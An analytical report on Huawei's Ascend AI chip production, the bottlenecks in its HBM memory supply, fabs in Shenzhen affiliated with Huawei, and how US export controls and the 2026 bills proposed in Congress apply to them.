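Each 910C needs eight stacks of HBM, so a shortage of memory can stop production however many logic dies Huawei has. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026. That would be enough for 250,000 chips, though SemiAnalysis estimated up to 300,000. If a quarter of the 250,000 failed in packaging and their memory couldn't be reused, about 190,000 would be left.

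SMIC could make logic dies for far more chips than this limit allows. At a 20% yield, 250,000 chips need about 2,600 wpm of logic capacity. A 50,000 wpm line devoted to Ascend would make enough working dies for them in under three weeks. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had memory for every logic die. While memory is this scarce, extra logic capacity adds few finished AI chips, whether it comes from transferred tools or new plants.

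Until 2026, Huawei avoided the worst of the shortage by using foreign memory. In December 2024, after months of leaks, the United States announced controls on HBM sales to China. According to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*, Huawei and other Chinese companies stockpiled 7 million Samsung units, probably worth over $1 billion, in the month before the controls took effect. SemiAnalysis estimates that China bought 13 million stacks in total, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, and expected them to run out around the end of 2025.

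The forecast for 2026 has held up only in part. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, five times as many as SemiAnalysis thought domestic HBM would allow. Half of these are 950PRs, a version of the new chip that probably uses slower memory similar to the DRAM in phones. Another 430,000 are 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and 80,000 are 950DTs, the faster version of the new chip, with smuggled HBM. Only the remaining 240,000 use HBM made in China.

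That last figure's closeness to the forecast of 250,000 is partly a coincidence. A 910C has eight stacks and a 950DT has four, so 240,000 units of the 950DT contain fewer than 1 million stacks. The two estimates also aren't independent, because Epoch AI took its figures for CXMT's HBM wafers from SemiAnalysis.

Actual HBM production may be lower still. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* said CXMT was on track to make HBM3, a more recent generation, by the end of 2026. But Downing found in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026) that no Chinese manufacturer had HBM in volume by late November, while Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. TrendForce cites a report that Huawei developed the 950's HBM itself, but Epoch AI thinks the memory in the 950PR sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM.

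SwaySure is one possible source of Huawei's unexplained memory, but no public evidence connects it to the shipments. Analysts attribute the proposed SwaySure fab to Huawei's need for HBM, according to it-daily, but the reported plan covers only DRAM. Making HBM from DRAM also requires drilling vertical connections through the dies, stacking them and testing the stacks, and some dies are lost at each step.

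Building HBM capacity can take a long time. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to use only about 5,000 of its roughly 250,000 wpm for HBM by the end of 2025, and SwaySure is far behind CXMT. Yandong's simpler line took about two and a half years to reach trial operation. Even at that pace, a SwaySure fab begun in July 2026 would start trials in early 2029, though using existing buildings might save time. Epoch AI expects SwaySure to have meaningful HBM capacity by 2030, which seems plausible but perhaps a little early.

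SwaySure could help sooner by making ordinary DRAM, which would let CXMT move some of its wafers to HBM. Huawei might also use SwaySure's memory directly if it keeps designing chips like the 950PR. But no source reports an agreement for either arrangement, and SwaySure would first need a process good enough to make the memory.

### Why the output estimates differ

Estimates of China's AI chip output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, estimated it at 200,000 chips at most. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, also cites people familiar with Huawei's plans who expected 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire uses 400,000 as his middle case and doubles it to 800,000 for a deliberately generous one, to show that Huawei would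 still trail Nvidia, the leading US designer of AI chips.

| Source | Estimate for 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | At most 200,000 | AI chips made in China; basis unclear |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans, cited by McGuire | 300,000–400,000 | Huawei's AI chips |
| Bloomberg, carried by Gulf News | About 300,000 910Cs; up to 1 million dies | Includes dies already in stock |
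| McGuire, generous case | 800,000 | 910Cs; an assumption |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | All Ascend chips |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | All Ascend chips, with dies from TSMC and SMIC |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Bloomberg's 300,000 910Cs would use 600,000 of its million dies, at two each. If the other 400,000 dies went into single-die 910Bs, Huawei would have made about 700,000 chips, which is not far from SemiAnalysis' total. McGuire's generous case requires more production than its chip count suggests, because it assumes 800,000 910Cs, whereas SemiAnalysis counts 653,000 and the rest of its total is simpler chips.

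McGuire attributes a much lower figure to SemiAnalysis, 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. This doesn't match SemiAnalysis' article, which gives 805,000 for 2025 and 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026 using domestic memory. He may have mistakenly applied the 2026 forecast to 2025.

The largest complication is a stock of Ascend dies made by TSMC, which Huawei ordered through shell companies in violation of US export controls. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million, enough for 1 million 910Cs before packaging losses. SemiAnalysis puts the number above 2.9 million, and McGuire puts it at nearly 3 million over 2023 and 2024. These dies belong in estimates of what Huawei shipped but not in estimates of what Chinese fabs could make. This could explain much of the gap between Kessler's figure and SemiAnalysis', though Kessler's may have been too low.

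Huawei's stock of TSMC dies was large enough to account for nearly all the Ascend chips it shipped in 2024 and 2025. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025. Together these chips contain roughly 2.0 to 2.2 million dies. If 25% of dies were lost in packaging, Huawei would have needed 2.6 to 3.0 million, about as many as SemiAnalysis thinks it got from TSMC. McGuire raises the possibility that SMIC made few or none of the 910-series dies, and a teardown cited by Epoch AI found TSMC logic and Korean memory in a 910C.

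SemiAnalysis disagrees about SMIC. It expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, though many would have to wait for HBM. On either view, the tools that the affiliated plants sold to SMIC probably added very few finished AI chips in 2025, because Huawei either had enough TSMC dies or lacked the HBM to use more.

The tools could matter more in 2026, as the TSMC stock runs out and Huawei moves to the 950. Epoch AI's estimate includes 1.07 million 950s. At the extrapolated yield, these would need about 4,400 wafers per month. SMIC could supply that even if its capacity never exceeded 20,000, but phone chips and other customers compete for the same capacity. Huawei had reportedly planned for less. People who spoke to Bloomberg in September 2025 expected 1.6 million dies in 2026, for 600,000 910C chips and 100,000 four-die chips.

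Even the higher number would not meet demand from Huawei's customers. At its Connect conference in September 2026, Huawei acknowledged that supply could not keep up with demand and brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026).

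## What the plants show about US export controls

US export controls give Huawei a reason to avoid being named as the owner of these plants. A few controls apply to machines sent anywhere in China. Most depend on what the buyer plans to make or who the buyer is, and a plant that Huawei directed but didn't own could pass both checks.

### The three kinds of control

The strictest controls block sales to every buyer in China, so the seller doesn't need to find out anything else about the buyer. These controls cover a short list of products, including the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits and, since December 2024, advanced high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

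End-use controls cover far more equipment, including many machines for etching, deposition, inspection and measurement. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the main rule as requiring a licence for any item under US jurisdiction if the seller knows it is for a Chinese plant that makes advanced chips. Logic chips count as advanced at roughly 14 nm and below. For DRAM, the 2022 limit was a half-pitch (a measure of how closely the circuit lines are packed) of 18 nm, so the 28 nm DRAM in the SwaySure rumour would probably fall outside it.

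US export controls depend heavily on what the buyer tells the seller. Officials told CSIS that suppliers often need no licence when a buyer promises, as Si'En and Pensun did, to make only older chips. CSIS also lists Huawei's own Dongguan fab among the legal buyers, but doesn't explain how the fab could buy legally while Huawei was on the Entity List. The fab may have bought its tools under another company's name.

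The Entity List applies to companies by name. Sellers need a licence to supply a listed company with anything under US jurisdiction, including spare parts, and the Bureau usually presumes that it will refuse. But in October 2024 many foreign-made machines were still outside US jurisdiction. According to Patel and colleagues, they fell under it only if more than 25% of their content was American. The US toolmaker Lam could not ship a certain advanced etching chamber to China from its American factories, but it could legally ship the same chamber from Malaysia, even to a listed customer, provided no US persons took part.

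Five weeks after that article, the Bureau introduced a tougher category of listing called Footnote 5. It extends the licence requirement to certain machines made abroad with US technology or components, but exempts shipments from some allies, including Japan and the Netherlands. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) counts 16 organisations in this category. Five of them are Huawei-affiliated plants.

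### When the Bureau listed each company

Pengxinwei was the first of the Shenzhen companies on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List and Conforming Removal* (2022) added it on 16 December 2022, citing a risk that it would divert goods to a company already listed. The notice didn't name that company, though it named Huawei in its reasons for listing the memory maker YMTC. Pengxinwei's connection to Huawei was already public, and Lincoln Daily News' *Biden blacklists China's YMTC, crackdowns on AI chip sector* mentioned it at the time.

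The other Shenzhen companies and Si'En followed almost two years later.

| Company | Listed | Reason in the notice | Footnote 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujian Jinhua | 2018 | Separate case, before the Huawei reports | Since 2 December 2024 |
| Pengxinwei | 16 December 2022 | Risk of diversion to an unnamed listed company | Since 2 December 2024 |
| Pensun | 2 December 2024 | Risk of helping Huawei make advanced chips | Yes |
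| SwaySure | 2 December 2024 | Same | Yes |
| Si'En | 2 December 2024 | Same | Yes |
| SiCarrier | 2 December 2024 | Same | No |
| Pengjin | In neither the 2022 nor the 2024 notice | – | – |
| DGGMT | In neither the 2022 nor the 2024 notice | – | – |

The Bureau may have added Pengjin or DGGMT to its list in a later notice. Among the listed plants, it considers applications to sell simpler equipment to Pensun and SwaySure case by case, but presumes it will refuse all applications to sell to Si'En. It didn't explain why Si'En, whose known products are the most ordinary, got the strictest terms.

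The press named Pensun, SwaySure and Si'En 16 months before the Bureau listed them, and news of a possible blacklist came out nine months before the listings. Most of the network's spending on foreign tools in 2023 and 2024 probably came before the listings. The listings couldn't recover those tools, though they could stop further purchases and make spare parts harder to get.

### Why a rule on subsidiaries would probably miss them

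In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security tried to stop listed companies from buying through their subsidiaries. Its Affiliates Rule automatically extended the restrictions to any firm in which listed companies hold at least 50%, directly or indirectly (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The Bureau suspended the rule on 10 November 2025, after an agreement with China. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027, and *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (DIGITIMES, 2026) connects this extension to the two countries' trade truce.

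While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, restrictions generally apply only to the listed companies, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule One Year Effective November 10*. Sellers are still supposed to check for signs that an unlisted subsidiary will pass goods to its listed parent.

Even if the rule were in force, it would probably not cover a plant owned by a city fund. Shenzhen's investment group reportedly owns both Pengjin and four listed companies, but sharing an owner with a listed company does not trigger the rule. The group itself would have to be listed, or listed companies would have to own at least half of it, and neither notice names the group. Huawei's money would count only if Huawei had used it to buy shares.

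JD Supra's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China* describes a further provision that requires a licence when a seller knows that a buyer has a listed owner but cannot determine the size of that owner's stake. This might apply to a plant in which Huawei held some shares, but not to one that Huawei supplied only with staff, technology and orders. The Bureau could cover such a plant by listing the city fund, but with the rule in force that would also restrict the fund's other majority-owned businesses, including any unconnected to Huawei.

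### The argument against listing fabs one by one

In October 2024 Patel and colleagues argued that the Entity List cannot keep up, because China can set up new companies faster than US officials list them. Their main example is Pengjin, a start-up that plans to make chips from gallium nitride, a material used in power electronics. Pengjin was building its cleanroom across the street from Pengxinwei. Unlike Pengxinwei, it was free to import nearly all the equipment needed for 7 nm logic.

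This example shows only that a transfer would have been easy. Nobody seems to have reported anyone moving tools across that street. Gallium nitride fabs have also mostly used smaller wafers than advanced logic fabs, so an order from Pengjin for 300 mm logic tools should have made a supplier suspicious. But Patel and colleagues were right about the wider risk. In the same quarter, Si'En and Pensun were negotiating the sale of their machines to SMIC. Moving the machines required a new US licence, according to CSIS, but the United States had little power to enforce this requirement inside China.

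Patel and colleagues therefore want officials to treat all Chinese fabs as one buyer and assume that a machine can end up in any of them. Officials would presume that imported equipment was for restricted use until the buyer proved otherwise, and would repeat their inspections after installation. Patel and colleagues also call for monthly updates to the Entity List, which is somewhat inconsistent with their claim that listing fabs one by one doesn't work.

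The toughest measure they propose is to lower the 25% threshold to zero, so that a machine with any American content would need a licence to go to a restricted fab. They expect this would cripple existing advanced fabs within six months, but concede that it would have drawbacks. Allies, especially the Netherlands, would resent US control over their companies, and China would retaliate. Toolmakers would have more reason to design American parts out of their machines, and suppliers would lose the operating data those machines send back from China. Controls would also have to cover some plants that make older chips, because those plants might be helping advanced ones.

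Equipment makers object that if only American companies stop selling, foreign rivals will take the orders and China will still get its tools. Patel and colleagues partly agree. Only Lam and Japan's Tokyo Electron make the cryogenic etching tools needed for advanced flash memory, so a ban on Lam alone would give the Chinese market to Tokyo Electron. Patel and colleagues want allies to impose the same restrictions on tools like these. They expect Chinese suppliers such as AMEC to win the business for simpler tools whatever the United States does.

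Patel and colleagues also reject the industry's warnings of serious financial harm. Applied Materials, another US toolmaker, grew faster than the equipment market in 2023, although it estimated that trade rules had closed off more than 10% of its Chinese market. But sales under leaky controls are a poor guide to sales under tight controls, because Patel and colleagues attribute much of the industry's boom to Chinese companies buying before the rules tightened.

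### Whether the controls work

CSIS concludes that export controls can slow but not stop China's progress. The worst policy, in its view, combines aggressive rules with large loopholes and weak enforcement, because it has nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls and none of the strategic benefits. CSIS thinks this describes US policy under the first Trump administration and for much of the Biden administration. In early 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security had fewer than 600 employees to oversee all US exports of technology with both civilian and military uses.

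The affiliated plants are good evidence that the export controls had loopholes. They bought machines that SMIC could not, and the Bureau listed most of the plants after they had done much of their buying. They are weaker evidence that controls slow China down, because new fabs often take years to start and it is hard to tell how much of the delay in the plants' advanced logic production came from the controls.

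Other well-known failures involve controls other than those on chipmaking tools. CSIS cites reporting on eight networks that smuggled Nvidia chips into China, each with deals worth more than $100 million. Stricter rules on chipmaking tools would not have prevented this smuggling or Huawei's use of shell companies to order chips from TSMC.

Patel and colleagues describe an automated overhead track that can carry wafers between a listed SMIC fab and an unlisted one, a more blatant version of the Pengjin problem. But SMIC is also the best evidence that countrywide bans on selling a tool to China can work. It reportedly ordered an EUV machine in 2018 and never received it. In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, written testimony to the Senate, Allen (2025) argues that Chinese chipmakers might be at or near parity with the world's leaders if they had been able to buy EUV machines.

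The ban on HBM sales to China also seems to have had an effect. SemiAnalysis' 2025 judgement that memory was the main limit on Huawei's AI chips still looks right for chips that need HBM. Huawei can't use a shell company in China to get round a ban that covers the whole country, but it could stockpile HBM before the ban, use smuggled HBM and design chips that probably don't need it.

McGuire's analysis for CFR instead compares Huawei with Nvidia and finds that Huawei is falling further behind. Huawei can make more chips every year and still fall behind because Nvidia is growing faster. Export controls probably explain much of Huawei's weakness, since they cut it off from TSMC and EUV, but they don't explain all of Nvidia's growth. The affiliated plants add little to this comparison until they make chips in volume.

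Critics argue that the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency, and the plants are some of the best evidence for this view. Huawei reportedly moved into chip production two years after US rules cut it off from TSMC. Allen accepts that controls made China more eager to replace foreign suppliers but says this is not enough for it to succeed. China advanced rapidly in solar cells and electric vehicles without US controls on either. He also argues from a Bernstein Research analysis that the difficulty of a technology predicts China's progress better than the strictness of the controls.

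Allen's account of YMTC supports his case less well. In 2019, before any significant US controls applied to it, the company and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full-time to remove American technology. Allen says YMTC feared future controls, which suggests that even the threat of controls can push companies towards Chinese suppliers.

The plants are an attempt at self-sufficiency, but so far they have spent billions on foreign machines. SiCarrier's tools are closer to the self-sufficiency that critics say the controls encourage. But continued sales of foreign tools can also help Chinese toolmakers. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese fabs often run the same experiments on domestic and foreign tools side by side to improve the domestic ones. Lifting the controls would therefore not necessarily slow Chinese toolmakers.

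### Legislation in 2026

The MATCH Act, which senators introduced in April, would make each plant's purpose less important. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* describes a ban on selling certain essential tools anywhere in China, including cryogenic etching tools and the immersion lithography machines that SMIC uses for 7 nm chips. The bill would also restrict sales and technical support to every fab run by Huawei, SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong or their affiliates. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*, lawmakers want to stop these companies from buying equipment for older fabs and later moving it to advanced ones.

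Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that an amendment has since removed cryogenic etching, leaving lithography as the only tool banned across China. That ban would not have prevented the transfer from Si'En and Pensun, which involved other tools. To bring the plants under the restrictions on Huawei's fabs, officials would still need to show that Huawei ran them or that they were its affiliates. Their case could depend largely on whether the final text defines an affiliate by ownership or by control.

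The bill's limits on servicing could matter more, because they would affect machines already in China. The Senate text, published by the U.S. Congress, would direct officials to press allies to require licences for servicing equipment at the covered fabs. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes this as a critical part of the bill. US persons are already barred from servicing restricted equipment, so the change would mainly affect Dutch and Japanese suppliers. Allies would have 150 days to show progress before the United States imposed the controls itself, according to the Office of Senator Andy Kim. Imposing them would cause much the same diplomatic friction as the zero threshold.

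In July, lawmakers moved to add three measures, apparently including the MATCH Act, to the annual defence bill, and Beijing condemned the move (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding a group of chip bills (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). It is unclear whether the MATCH Act is still among them, and Congress had not yet passed the package.

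*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the AI Overwatch Act as the main bill in the group. The act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The ban would not change the plants' access to equipment, but it could increase demand for the Ascend chips they are reportedly meant to supply.
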